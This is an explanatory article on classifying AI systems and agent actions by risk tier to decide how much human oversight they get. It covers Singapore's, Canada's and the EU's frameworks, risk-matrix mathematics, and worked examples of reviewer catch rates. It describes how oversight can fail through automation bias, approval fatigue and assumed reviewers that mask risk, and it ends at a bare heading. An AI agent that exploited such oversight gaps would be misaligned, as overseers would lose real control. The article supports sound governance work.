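# Classifying AI actions by risk before choosing the level of human oversight

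## What is classified, and what human oversight can consist of

Risk-based oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means sorting AI systems, decisions or actions by the harm they could do, then using the result to choose how closely a person must watch the AI and whether a person must approve or make the decision. Governments, regulators and companies use it to direct human attention, which is scarce and expensive, to the cases where a mistake would matter most. The classes are called risk tiers and often have names such as low, medium and high. The person, organisation or program that assigns the tier is called the rater.

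A single oversight rule does not suit every use of AI. When an online grocer's program suggests foods based on past purchases, the shopper ignores a poor suggestion. But if a bank's program wrongly refuses a loan, the applicant may never learn the reason and may lose the house they hoped to buy before anyone notices the mistake. Requiring an employee to approve every output would protect the applicant, but the grocer would have to pay people to check millions of harmless suggestions. Dropping the requirement for both would suit the grocer but leave the applicant exposed.

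### The two-step procedure

Usually, a rater assigns a risk tier, and the organisation then applies the oversight set for that tier. Raters look mainly at severity (how bad the harm would be if the AI's output or action were wrong) and likelihood (how probable the harm is). Many also consider reversibility (whether, how fast and at what cost someone can undo the action).

The grocery example comes from the *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020), a voluntary guide for companies from Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC). PDPC uses a matrix of the severity and probability of harm. It rates the severity of a bad food recommendation as low, "since individuals ultimately decide whether to make the purchase", and concludes that no human needs to intervene. The retailer should still repeat the assessment regularly, because both the harm and society's view of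 it can change.

Canada requires federal departments to use a version of this procedure. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The score places a project in one of four impact levels, from Level I (little or no impact) to Level IV (very high impact), and the level determines the department's duties. Departments complete the questionnaire when design begins and again before the system goes into use. Under the April 2023 text of the secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, systems at the two lower levels may make decisions without direct human involvement, but a human must make the final decision at the two higher levels. The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, but the secretariat's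 guidance of May 2026 still bases the extent of human involvement on the impact level.

Some versions add a step before assessing risk. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) first identifies what the AI does, whose well-being or safety it affects, and which rules apply. It then assesses the risk and matches it to a form of oversight, and it tries this sequence on bank loan approvals, predictions of student performance and patient scheduling. It keeps a person monitoring even low-risk systems, whereas the grocery example from Singapore's PDPC involves nobody, so two raters can agree that a system is low-risk and still disagree about whether anyone should monitor it.

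### What receives a tier

A risk tier can apply to a whole system, a type of decision or a single action, and the choice affects what an overseer can learn from the tier.

Rating a whole system is the simplest arrangement, because one assessment before launch covers everything the system later does. The European Union's AI Act largely works this way, and its Article 14 requires human oversight of "high-risk AI systems". PDPC describes a similar process inside the payments company Mastercard, which gives each proposed AI project an initial risk score based on factors such as the data involved and the effect on individuals. A council of senior staff reviews high-risk projects, while low-risk projects proceed straight to development.

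A system may serve several purposes, however, and the harm depends on the purpose. The same text-reading software could sort a department's mail or help to reject a claim for benefits. The Canadian directive describes its levels by the effects of decisions, from Level I, where they are often reversible and brief, to Level IV, where they are often irreversible and perpetual. In practice, Canada also assesses the system, since the questionnaire that produces the level has sections on the algorithm, the data and the project as a whole.

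Classifying individual actions has become more important with the spread of AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks in several steps, such as sending email, editing files or making payments. A framework for agents issued by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority in January 2026 advises organisations to define checkpoints that require human approval, such as before high-stakes or irreversible actions. A bank's agent, for example, might answer questions about opening hours, correct addresses and close accounts. A single tier for the whole agent would either have a clerk check every answer about opening hours or let the agent close accounts unsupervised. Assigning a tier to each action avoids both problems but requires many more ratings, some of which a program may have to make while the agent is running.

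### Three modes of oversight

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor an AI system's operation and output, and intervene when needed to reduce risk. They judge its effectiveness by how far it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm. To intervene, the overseer needs enough understanding to recognise a problem and enough control to act on it. A clerk who notices a wrong refusal but has no authority to change it is not overseeing the system in this sense.

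PDPC distinguishes three modes, and its names for them are now common.

**Human-in-the-loop** means that nothing takes effect until a person approves or decides. In PDPC's example, a doctor uses AI to identify possible diagnoses and treatments for an unfamiliar condition, then makes the final decision on both. The AI has to supply enough information for an informed decision, such as the factors behind its suggestion and the weight of each.

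**Human-over-the-loop**, also called human-on-the-loop, means that the AI acts by itself while a person monitors it and can step in. PDPC gives the example of satellite navigation, where the system plans the route and the driver can change it on the way, for instance because of unexpected congestion, without reprogramming anything. This fits a little loosely, because the driver also picks one of several routes at the start, which is closer to approval. A factory robot that works until a supervisor presses the stop button would be a clearer example.

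**Human-out-of-the-loop** means the AI acts without a person overseeing individual decisions. PDPC's example is a program that recommends products to customers based on their demographic and behavioural profiles. Another example is airline scheduling in which a model forecasts demand and disruptions and a second program uses the forecast to rearrange flights.

One product can need more than one mode of oversight. PDPC describes Suade Labs, whose software helps banks meet reporting rules. A wrong recommendation could put a bank in breach of the law, and interpreting the results takes expertise, so Suade uses a human-in-the-loop approach for the software's main work. It uses a human-over-the-loop approach for adjusting the model. The model automatically favours false alarms over missed problems, and people can alter that balance for customers who prefer the reverse.

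Speed can also rule out a mode of oversight, so a high risk tier does not always lead to approval by a person. PDPC notes that keeping a human in the loop would be unfeasible in high-speed financial trading and impractical in a driverless car. For safety-critical systems, it recommends that a person be able to take control or, where that is impossible, that the system be able to shut down safely.

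### Oversight before and after the decision

The three modes all describe a person's role at the moment of a decision. Organisations also use controls that apply before or after that moment, or that supplement the person's role during it.

The most common form of human oversight is sampling after the fact, in which a person examines a selection of the AI's past cases or its overall statistics. Gaube and colleagues give the example of software that looks for bleeding in brain scans. A radiologist corrects individual reports as they come in, while others follow the system's performance over many patients and may have it retrained. Data gathered over days or weeks can reveal patterns that no single case would show, such as worse results for one group of people. But sampling mostly prevents future harm and does little for a patient whose scan nobody selected.

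Two-person approval is a stricter form of human-in-the-loop. The AI Act requires it for remote biometric identification systems, which match people's faces or other bodily features to a database. At least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. The protection depends on the checks being separate, since a second reviewer who signs because the first one did adds very little.

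An appeal lets the affected person trigger the review. The Canadian directive requires departments to give clients any applicable means of challenging a decision. Appeals take little staff time because people review only disputed cases, but they depend on the affected person knowing that a machine made or helped make the decision, suspecting an error and having time to object. They also work badly for harm that nobody can undo, and PDPC treats the ability to obtain recourse as a corollary of reversibility.

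The strictest option is a ban on automation, where the organisation does not allow the AI to take the action at all. Rajah & Tann's *RT AI Toolkit*, a law firm's guide to the Singapore framework for agents, gives an example with three tiers of action. The agent cannot carry out actions in the top tier, such as changing who has permission to use a system, because they have high severity and limited reversibility.

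Any form of oversight that relies on a person checking machine output has two weaknesses. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, as when a loan officer sees a poor score and stops reading the file. Approval fatigue is the decline in attention when a person has to approve many actions in a row. Someone who has approved forty harmless file edits may approve the next action without noticing that it deletes the folder. IMDA considers automation bias a bigger concern as agents become more capable, and it recommends regular audits of the human oversight itself. The updated version of its framework, published on 20 May 2026, includes case studies of how organisations have dealt with the problem, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Gaube and colleagues note that overseers can miss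 errors and even introduce new ones. They are most worried about arrangements that create an illusion of control by making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it.

### Levels of automation

These distinctions are older than modern AI. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied how a human operator and a computer should divide the work of controlling remote underwater vehicles with mechanical arms. Their report became the source of a scale of ten levels of automation. In its widely used later wording, the scale starts with a computer that offers no help and ends with one that decides and acts while ignoring the human. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion only if the human approves. At level 6, it gives the human a limited time to veto and then goes ahead. The difference is large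 in practice, because a supervisor who isn't paying attention blocks the action at level 5 but lets it through at level 6.

A single scale of automation cannot show that a machine may do one part of a job alone and leave another part entirely to people. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore separates four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can set a different level of automation for each. For example, a lender could let software collect an applicant's records and calculate a score without supervision, have an officer decide whether to accept or refuse the application, and then have the software send the letter.

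Parasuraman and colleagues also proposed criteria for choosing the level. The primary criteria were effects on the human operator: mental workload, situation awareness, complacency and loss of skill. The secondary criteria included the reliability of the automation and the severity of a wrong outcome. Present-day tier systems largely reverse this order, starting with the harm and then considering the reviewer.

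### Risk before and after safeguards

Whether to choose the reviewer after classifying the action depends on which risk the tier is meant to measure. Inherent risk is the risk before any safeguard, including human review. For example, a bank's model might wrongly refuse 50 of every 1,000 applicants if nobody checked its decisions. Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards. If a loan officer stops 30 of those 50 refusals, 20 applicants are still harmed. This residual figure depends on how many refusals the officer is assumed to stop. If the officer stops only 10, it doubles to 40, while the inherent figure stays at 50.

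The Canadian questionnaire counts some safeguards when setting the risk level, but not others. Its risk questions produce a raw score of up to 169 points. A department that earns at least 80% of the available mitigation points, for measures such as consultation, data quality checks, privacy protection and an appeals process, may deduct 15% from the raw score. A project with 90 raw points is at 53% of the maximum, which is Level III. The deduction lowers it to 45%, which is Level II, and under the 2023 text this removed the requirement for a human to make the final decision. Once the level is set, carrying out the duties attached to it does not lower it, so a department cannot add the human reviewer that Level III requires and then claim to be at Level II.

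The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that the directive also covers systems that only assist an officer, including those where the officer makes the final decision. In PDPC's grocery example, by contrast, the severity is low because a person, the shopper, makes the decision.

These differences lead to three views on the order of the steps. The first is that the rater should assess the stakes as if no human reviewer existed, and only then choose the oversight. The second is that the rating should account for the human's role, so that a system that only advises a person can receive a lower tier than one that decides alone. The third, which has developed around AI agents, is that a tier fixed in advance is too coarse, and each action should be rated just before the agent takes it.

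## How a risk classification is built

The designer of a risk classification has to decide what to rate, which harms count, how judgements about those harms become a tier, and what each tier requires. Most of the methods are older than AI governance and come from engineering, defence and public health, where researchers have also studied how these methods fail.

### The unit and the harm

The designer first decides what each risk rating will cover. PDPC describes Grab, a Singapore company that offers rides, food delivery and payments. Its AI matches drivers with passengers more than 5,000 times a minute. Grab judged that a poor match rarely endangers anyone, so it lets the AI make the matches alone and keeps reviewing the model's overall performance. Its AI for detecting safety incidents needs a separate tier, because missing an incident could be far worse than making a poor match.

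The designer then identifies the possible harms and who would suffer them. PDPC leaves the definition of harm to each organisation, because a hospital worries about wrong diagnoses and a clothing shop about poor recommendations. It counts harm to organisations as well as individuals, and warns that some harms appear only across a group. A rater who considered one investor at a time would miss, for example, that if enough investors follow the same stock-picking program, they may buy and sell together and make the market more volatile.

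An action's severity rating can depend heavily on whose losses it includes. A retailer that considered only its own losses might rate wrongly deleting the account of a customer who rarely buys anything as trivial, even though the customer could lose years of receipts and warranties.

### Lists and scores

The two main designs are a list and a score. With a list, the drafters decide in advance which uses belong in which tier, and the rater only checks whether a case is on the list. The EU's AI Act relies heavily on a list of high-risk uses. With a score, the rater answers questions about each case and a formula turns the answers into a tier, as in Canada's questionnaire.

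A list is quick to apply and gives a company little room to argue its own system into a lower tier. But its drafters had typical cases in mind, so an entry for "refunds" would put a $5 refund and a $5,000 refund in the same tier, and a use that nobody foresaw has no entry. A score can deal with both problems, but every rater has to make judgements that the drafters of a list make only once, and raters often disagree.

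An organisation can also keep a short list of the clearest cases and score the rest. For example, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes agents that need approval only at critical steps, such as deleting a database or making a payment above a set amount.

### Factors and scales

*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) divides scoring into five phases: choosing the factors, rating each one, combining the ratings, ranking the results or applying a threshold, and deciding what to do. General methods usually have two or three factors. They almost always include impact (severity) and probability, and some add control, meaning someone's ability to prevent or reduce the harm.

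Adding control as a factor can lower a risk score even though the hazard is as severe as before. Krisper gives the example of Failure Mode and Effects Analysis, an engineering method that multiplies severity by other factors, including how easily someone could detect the fault, so good detection lowers the score. In an AI classification, a factor such as "an employee checks the output" would work the same way. The score would then measure residual risk instead of inherent risk, and someone who saw only the final number could not tell how much of it depended on the employee.

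Specialised methods often use many factors and give each a weight. In 2018 Austria's public employment service introduced a scheme that estimated a person's chance of finding work by adding up weighted factors such as age, gender, education and career history. According to Krisper, the weights came from historical data and reproduced society's bias, so women scored lower than men. Factors can also overlap. A retailer that scored both "number of customers affected" and "total refunds affected" would largely count the same thing twice.

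Each factor then needs a scale with definitions that raters can apply. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) adapts one from Britain's National Health Service. Very low severity means a minimal injury with no time off work, medium severity means an injury that adds 4 to 15 days to a hospital stay, and very high severity includes death and irreversible health effects. The paper's frequency levels rise tenfold at each step, with "medium" running from about 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100.

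Loose wording makes it unclear where one level ends and the next begins. The car safety standard ISO 26262 puts situations that most drivers meet "a few times a year" at one level and those an average driver meets at least once a month at the next. Krisper asks where the border lies. A situation that arises eight times a year could reasonably go in either level.

Steps on these scales are rarely equal. On the United Kingdom's National Risk Register, each likelihood level is five times as probable as the one below it, so numbering the levels 1 to 5 makes the differences look much smaller than they are. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two online experiments with 2,699 people in total. People understood the matrix better when the labels grew in the same way, as in 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625, but a matrix was not always better than a short paragraph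 of text.

### Singapore's two-by-two matrix

PDPC's simple matrix rates the probability and severity of harm as either high or low, which gives four cells, but PDPC does not say where low becomes high or which mode of oversight belongs in each cell. PDPC's one-page summary, *Responsible AI Made Easy for Organisations*, instead places the three modes along a single line, with human-out-of-the-loop at the low end and human-in-the-loop at the high end. Neither version specifies how to handle harm that is severe but unlikely, or minor but likely.

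The online grocer's food recommendations are an easy case because the low severity of an unwanted suggestion leads to human-out-of-the-loop whether its probability is high or low, which depends on how well the program works. PDPC calls this a simple illustration and suggests that organisations try the method on harder cases. A bank with an accurate lending model would be a harder case. Its wrongful refusals would be severe but rare, and the matrix does not specify which mode to use for that combination.

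A footnote to the matrix lists other factors that organisations may consider: the nature of the harm (physical or intangible), its reversibility, and whether it is feasible or meaningful for a person to take part. Nature and reversibility describe the harm, so a rater can reflect them in the severity. Feasibility concerns the reviewer, and Grab took it into account because nobody could check 5,000 matches a minute. A company should probably use feasibility only to choose the oversight, not to score the risk. Otherwise a dangerous system could end up in a low tier because it runs too fast for anyone to check.

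The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) drew on Singapore's approach for its own guide to AI governance. The guide adds that companies should record the behaviour of systems and users for audits, whatever the level of human involvement (ASEAN, 2024). The ASEAN Magazine's *A Business-friendly ASEAN Guide for AI Ethics and Governance* describes the same two axes, probability and severity.

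### Combining the scores

Finer scales need a rule for combining the ratings, and the choice of rule can change which risk ranks higher. Suppose a retailer rates the possible errors of its AI customer service agent from 1 to 5 for severity and likelihood. Wrongly deleting an account rates 5 for severity, because the customer loses everything in it, and 1 for likelihood. A late refund rates 2 for severity and 3 for likelihood.

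| Rule | Deleting an account | Late refund | Ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply the factors | 5 × 1 = 5 | 2 × 3 = 6 | Late refund |
| Add the factors | 5 + 1 = 6 | 2 + 3 = 5 | Deletion |
| Take the highest factor | 5 | 3 | Deletion |

*Critical risk identification in construction projects using 2D and 3D risk matrices* notes that multiplication is the traditional rule. It imitates expected loss, the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. Krisper objects that the numbers 1 to 5 are ordinal, meaning that they show only the order of the levels. A severity of 4 is worse than a severity of 2, but not necessarily twice as bad. Relabelling the levels 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 reverses the ranking of the deletion and the refund, although neither action has changed. The deletion now scores 625 × 1 = 625, and the refund scores 5 × 25 = 125.

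Adding ratings works when every step on each scale multiplies the underlying quantity by the same factor. If each level of severity is ten times as bad as the last and each level of likelihood is ten times as probable, adding the levels ranks risks in the same order as multiplying the underlying quantities, because the levels work like logarithms. ISO 26262 adds its ratings for severity, exposure and controllability, and Krisper describes all three scales as logarithmic. But if severity rises tenfold at each step and likelihood only doubles, a plain sum gives likelihood far too much influence.

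Using the higher of the severity and likelihood scores as the risk score keeps a low likelihood from offsetting a terrible outcome. But it can also overrate a minor annoyance. An agent that always greets customers by an outdated surname has severity 1 and likelihood 5, so it scores 5, the same as one that deletes a customer's account.

Weights let the designer favour one factor. In *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, Wall (2011) reproduces a US Army matrix that weights likelihood at 0.4 and severity at 0.6, and complains that nobody explains these weights. Wall writes the rule as a product, where such weights could not affect the ranking, but the scores printed in the cells are weighted sums. With the retailer's ratings, the weighted sum would be 3.4 for the deletion and 2.4 for the refund.

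### Cut-offs, duties and new ratings

Cut-offs turn scores into tiers. Suppose the retailer multiplies its ratings and calls 1 to 5 low, 6 to 12 medium and anything above 12 high. The deletion is then low-risk and the late refund medium-risk. If only medium- and high-risk actions need a clerk's approval, the agent will need approval for the late refund but not for the deletion. If the low tier ended at 4, both would need approval.

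Krisper finds that designers often choose thresholds for simplicity. In ISO 26262, totals up to 6 fall in the lowest class, and each total from 7 to 10 has its own class. Moving a borderline case from the top class to the one below can halve the work of developing a product, so a carmaker has a strong financial interest in scoring the case one point lower on one scale.

No formula can determine how much harm people should accept. Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) argue in *Risk Tiers*, a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative about the most advanced AI systems, that the number of tiers and the cut-offs should depend on society's tolerance for risk. For instance, society might accept a 1% chance of a serious harm but reject a 5% chance. They say that who sets the levels of acceptable risk is a political question, and that companies were setting them where regulators had not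 stepped in.

They also want organisations to attach duties to each tier in advance. A company that waits until a system is ready for release will be choosing precautions just when they would delay it. Kandikatla and Radeljić recommend human monitoring even for low-risk systems, and human-in-the-loop oversight for medium- and high-risk ones. For sensitive or critical situations they add "human-in-command", in which people hold ultimate authority over the system, even if it does some work autonomously.

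The last design decision is what triggers a new rating. Caputo and colleagues recommend fixed points throughout a system's life, from before its main training until after its release. The ASEAN guide includes an example from the Singapore government, whose teams build products on large language models. A team can experiment internally without approval, but it needs approval each time the product is about to reach more people, first before testing with outside users and again before full release.

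After release, changes in what a system is allowed to do matter as much as changes to its software. If the retailer raised its agent's refund limit from $50 to $5,000, the old severity rating would be wrong even if the software stayed the same.

### Cox's criticism of risk matrices

The best-known criticism of this method is *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), by the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox. Cox studied the mathematics of tables that convert frequency and severity ratings into priority levels. His basic test is whether a matrix ranks risks in the same order as their expected loss.

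A risk matrix often fails to rank risks by expected loss. For example, a matrix might score probability and severity from 0 to 1 and divide both scales at 0.5. A risk with severity 0.51 and probability 0.51 then lands in the top cell, with an expected loss of 0.26. A risk with severity 0.49 and probability 0.99 lands in a lower cell, although its expected loss is 0.49, nearly twice as large.

Cox set out three conditions for a matrix that makes as few such errors as possible. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains them for practitioners:

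- **Weak consistency:** every risk in the top tier has a higher expected loss than every risk in the bottom tier.
- **Betweenness:** a small rise in probability and severity cannot move a risk from the bottom tier straight to the top.
- **Consistent colouring:** risks of equal size get the same tier, so far as that is possible.

A risk matrix can never satisfy consistent colouring completely. On a graph of probability against severity, points with the same expected loss form a downward-sloping curve, but the cells have straight edges, so some cells must contain both larger and smaller risks. Cox applies the condition strictly to the top and bottom tiers and allows such mixtures in the tiers between them.

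A top-tier cell cannot share an edge with a bottom-tier cell. The curve of equal expected loss through the middle of that edge would run through both cells, so part of the bottom-tier cell would have a higher expected loss than part of the top-tier cell. This breaks weak consistency, so a matrix needs at least three tiers.

A two-by-two matrix fails betweenness even with three tiers. If a risk's probability and severity both rise from 0.49 to 0.51, it moves from the lowest cell to the highest, though its expected loss rises only from 0.24 to 0.26. If an organisation using Singapore's matrix gave the low-low cell no oversight and required full approval for the high-high cell, it could treat two nearly identical estimates in opposite ways.

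Cox proved from the three conditions that every cell in the bottom row and the left-hand column must be in the bottom tier, and that no cell in the second row or second column can be in the top tier. With three tiers, a three-by-three matrix therefore has only one possible pattern, with five low cells, three medium and one high. A four-by-four matrix also has only one, with seven low cells, five medium and four high. Few designers seem to follow these patterns. JPT's *Risk management*, a summary of research on matrices in the oil industry, reports that most of the papers examined had inconsistent colours, with some red cells less risky than some yellow ones.

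The theorem implies that a matrix can meet all of Cox's conditions and still give rare disasters the lightest oversight. The bottom row contains the least likely events, including the most severe ones. They belong in the bottom tier because the row extends down to a probability of zero, where the expected loss is close to zero however bad the outcome. The retailer's wrongful deletions would go in that tier too.

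Cox also found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. One reason is range compression, in which very different risks get the same rating. If both scales rise tenfold at each step, the largest risk in a single cell can be about 100 times the smallest.

Krisper retells another of Cox's examples, about two fuel spills. One spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, both would arguably count as frequent. The small spill has negligible severity and is rated medium, while the large one is rated high. Yet the small spills add up to 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much fuel as the large one.

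Cox found that when hazards become less frequent as their severity rises, a matrix can be "worse than useless", leading to worse decisions than picking at random. Vatanpour and colleagues set out the relationship Cox used, in which frequency equals a constant minus severity. If the constant is 0.75 and both axes are again cut at 0.5, a hazard with severity 0.4 has frequency 0.35 and an expected loss of 0.14, and it falls in the low-low cell. A hazard with severity 0.7 has frequency 0.05 and an expected loss of 0.035, but it falls in a medium cell. Every hazard in the medium cells has a smaller expected loss than every hazard in the low cell. In practice, more severe hazards are commonly less frequent, because people work hardest to prevent the worst accidents.

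Vatanpour and colleagues tested the problem on Canadian data about twelve infections that can spread through blood transfusions. Frequency and severity were strongly negatively correlated (−0.81), as Cox's argument requires. The matrix still ranked the real infections correctly, with larger risks in the medium tier than in the low tier. Range compression was severe, as the largest risk in the low tier was a thousand times the smallest. The researchers produced a wrong ranking only after adding four invented hazards to fill gaps in the data. They concluded that the flaw is real but was limited in this case, and that a matrix should inform decisions but not determine them.

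That advice is hard to follow when the tier is supposed to determine the level of oversight. If a low rating automatically removes the reviewer, nobody is left to notice that the rating was wrong.

### Overrides, finer scales and expected loss

Some practitioners defend matrices on more modest grounds. The risk consultant Julian Talbot (2018) argues that they prompt discussion, which can be more useful than the rating, and make priorities somewhat more consistent. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* presents the matrix as a screening tool for deciding which issues to treat first. Cox himself recommended using matrices with caution and clearly explaining the judgements behind each one, while Krisper would abandon them altogether.

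The simplest fix is an override rule that raises the tier for severe or irreversible harm, whatever the score. IMDA's advice to require approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions follows this approach. The retailer could require a person to approve every deletion, which would override the multiplied score of 5 without changing the formula. It would still have to define "irreversible". If the company can restore deleted accounts on request for 30 days, a deletion is arguably reversible during that period, provided the customer notices in time. Too broad a definition would send so many actions to reviewers that the tiers would save little work.

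Finer scales separate risks that a coarse matrix lumps together. *The risk matrix approach*, a paper on using matrices to write medical guidelines, describes choosing five levels on each axis to try to improve resolution. But raters need enough information to tell the levels apart. *A review of qualitative risk assessment in animal health* warns that extra levels can reduce accuracy and confidence when data are limited. A retailer that has never used an AI agent may be able to tell "rare" from "common", but it has little basis for choosing between level 2 and level 3.

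Another fix is to have the rater estimate several probabilities instead of choosing a single cell in the matrix. Taggart and Wilke designed a system like this for weather warnings at Australia's Bureau of Meteorology (*Warnings based on risk matrices*, 2025). For heavy rain in Sydney, the forecaster estimates the probability of more than 100 millimetres in a day, then of more than 150 and more than 200. Each threshold has its own column in the matrix, and the estimate determines the cell in that column. The service issues the highest warning level among those cells.

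The categories overlap on purpose. Suppose one forecast gives a 9% chance each of moderate, severe and extreme rain, and another gives an 11% chance of moderate rain and no chance of anything worse. If a warning needs a probability of at least 10% in a single category, the second forecast produces a yellow warning and the first produces none, even though the first has a 27% chance of at least moderate rain. With overlapping categories, the first forecast also produces at least a yellow warning.

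A rater could estimate the chances that an AI agent's action will cause at least minor harm, at least serious harm and at least catastrophic harm. An action with several possible outcomes then doesn't need a single severity score. But estimating these chances for a new AI agent is much harder than estimating the chance of rain.

The most radical reply is to drop the levels and estimate expected loss directly. Suppose the retailer's agent wrongly deletes an account in 1 of every 10,000 conversations, at a cost of $2,000 to the customer. The expected loss is 20 cents per conversation. If a refund is late in 1 of every 20 conversations, at a cost of $3, the expected loss is 15 cents. The deletion is now the larger risk, and the retailer can see by how much. But if the true deletion rate is 1 in 100,000, its expected loss falls to 2 cents, and the late refund is by far the larger risk. Before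 launch, the retailer would probably not know which rate was right. Krisper therefore recommends estimating ranges and probability distributions, which at least show the uncertainty.

Expected loss also treats one ruined customer as equal to many slightly inconvenienced ones if the totals match. Wall argues that a measure of risk must include how the decision-maker feels about the possible outcomes. Given his invented forecast of earthquake costs over 20 years, a manager who regards any cost above 20 units as a loss finds the risk significant, while one whose threshold is above about 27.8 finds it insignificant. Both managers use the same forecast, so better data would not settle their disagreement.

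Caputo and colleagues favour numerical estimates where possible, but they think some harms, such as damage to fundamental rights, may be inherently qualitative. For these, they suggest describing a harmful scenario in advance, with the top tier representing the full scenario and the lower tiers representing parts of it. A benefits office, for example, might reserve its top tier for a system that could wrongly cut off a whole group of claimants, and use a lower tier for a system that could delay some of their payments.

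## The case for rating the stakes before choosing the oversight

On the strictest view, the rater sets an action's risk tier from its inherent risk alone, before anyone discusses reviewers or staffing. People who hold this view can still support human review, but they object to counting its benefits before anyone knows whether it works.

The European Union's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2026), describes roughly this order, advising organisations to make oversight proportionate to the risk, with more formal and robust processes where automated decisions are likely to put people's rights at high risk. It adds that the effectiveness of oversight depends significantly on how an organisation designs and runs it. Before launch, a rater cannot know how well the organisation will do this.

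### How an assumed reviewer can hide a risk

Suppose a construction company uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers. When a message gives new bank details for a supplier, there is a 1% chance that it comes from a fraudster, in which case the company loses $100,000. The inherent expected loss is therefore $1,000 per such payment. The company tolerates an expected loss of up to $500 and calls anything below that low-risk.

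A manager proposes that a clerk approve each of these payments, and assumes a catch rate (the share of wrong or dangerous AI outputs that a reviewer stops) of 90%. If the manager is right, the residual expected loss is 10% of $1,000, or $100. A rater who includes the clerk's review before rating the action compares $100 with the $500 limit and calls the action low-risk. But if the clerk glances at the form and stops only 15% of the frauds, the residual expected loss is $850, well above the limit. The rater has then rated the action too low, despite knowing the fraud rate and the size of the loss exactly.

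If company policy exempts low-risk actions from approval, the clerk whose work justified the low rating no longer checks the action, and the expected loss returns to $1,000.

A rater who starts from the inherent figure of $1,000 puts the action above the limit whichever catch rate is right. The company can still rely on the clerk, but it first has to test its guess about the catch rate and show that the clerk stops at least half of the frauds, which would bring the figure down to $500.

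Rating first also makes it harder to fit the tiers to the available staff. Say the company makes 80 payments to new bank details each day, and the clerk has time to check 50 properly. A manager who sets the tiers with the clerk's workload in mind will be tempted to rate 30 of the payments as low-risk. If the ratings come first, the company has 80 high-risk payments and is 30 checks short. It may hire another clerk, delay some payments or accept the extra risk, but it can't overlook the shortage.

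Even frameworks that assess risk first can let assumptions about the human reviewer affect the rating. Kandikatla and Radeljić combine the consequence of a wrong decision with "model influence", the weight the AI's output carries relative to other evidence. In their matrix, a decision with high consequences is high-risk if the AI's influence is high, but only medium-risk if its influence is low. They rate bank loan approval high on both. But a bank could lower its system's rating to medium by stating that loan officers treat the score as one factor among many. Whether officers do so is as uncertain as the clerk's catch rate.

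Rating the stakes first does not protect the rating from other bad estimates. If the true fraud rate is 0.4%, the inherent expected loss is $400, and the payments are low-risk even without a clerk. A manager who knows that a high tier will require a second clerk may also estimate the fraud rate with that in mind, so the company would do better to give the rating to someone who doesn't pay for the reviewers.

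### When a review is worth its cost

Once the tier is set, the company has to decide whether a reviewer is the right response. A review pays for itself when:

likelihood × loss × catch rate > cost of the review

The left side is the expected loss that the reviewer prevents. Suppose each review costs $200 in staff time and delay.

| | Catch rate of 90% | Catch rate of 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss prevented | $900 | $150 |
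| Cost of the review | $200 | $200 |
| Net result per payment | $700 gained | $50 lost |
| Residual expected loss | $100 | $850 |
| Within the $500 limit? | Yes | No |

The review breaks even at a catch rate of 20%, but the remaining expected loss stays above the company's limit until the catch rate reaches 50%. Between those rates, the clerk's review is worth paying for but doesn't bring the loss within the limit. At 30%, for example, the review costs $200 and prevents $300 of expected loss, but $700 remains.

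At 15%, the clerk costs more than the frauds the clerk prevents, which is a reason to drop this review. On the strict view, the tier stays the same, because the agent working alone still has an expected loss of twice the limit. The company could improve the review, for instance by having the clerk phone the supplier on a number already on file. Otherwise, it needs a different safeguard, or it should stop the agent from making these payments.

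The formula leaves out the reviewer's own mistakes. Orrie Dinstein and Jaymin Kim, of the insurance broker Marsh McLennan, warn in an article for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that people can compound an AI system's errors. They give the example of photo software that corrects noise and colour by fixed criteria, where they expect constant human intervention to cause more errors than it removes. If the clerk wrongly blocked 2% of genuine payments at a cost of $1,000 each, that would add about $20 to the cost of each review. This is small compared with an inherent expected loss of $1,000, but it is more than the clerk could save by reviewing an action with an inherent expected loss of $10.

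A company also needs the inherent figure to decide where to put a reviewer. Suppose the agent also makes 920 routine payments a day, each with an expected loss of $2. If the clerk spends all 50 checks on payments to new bank details and has a catch rate of 90%, the checks prevent $45,000 of expected loss a day. Fifty checks on payments picked at random from all 1,000 would prevent about $3,700. With a catch rate of 15%, both amounts are much smaller, but the targeted checks still prevent about twelve times as much. As long as the clerk is equally good at checking both kinds of payment, the company can direct the clerk's attention correctly without knowing the catch rate.

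Dinstein and Kim recommend a similar procedure without the arithmetic. They suggest that an organisation first identify where its AI makes consequential decisions, such as those with financial, legal or health outcomes, and consider putting a human in the loop there. A customer service chatbot that helps someone find a form may need only periodic checks, while one that approves reimbursements may need a person to approve each case. They also suggest choosing the reviewer according to what could go wrong. An experienced customer service representative with authority to intervene would review refunds, and someone with recruiting experience would review the screening of job applications.

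### Canada's directive

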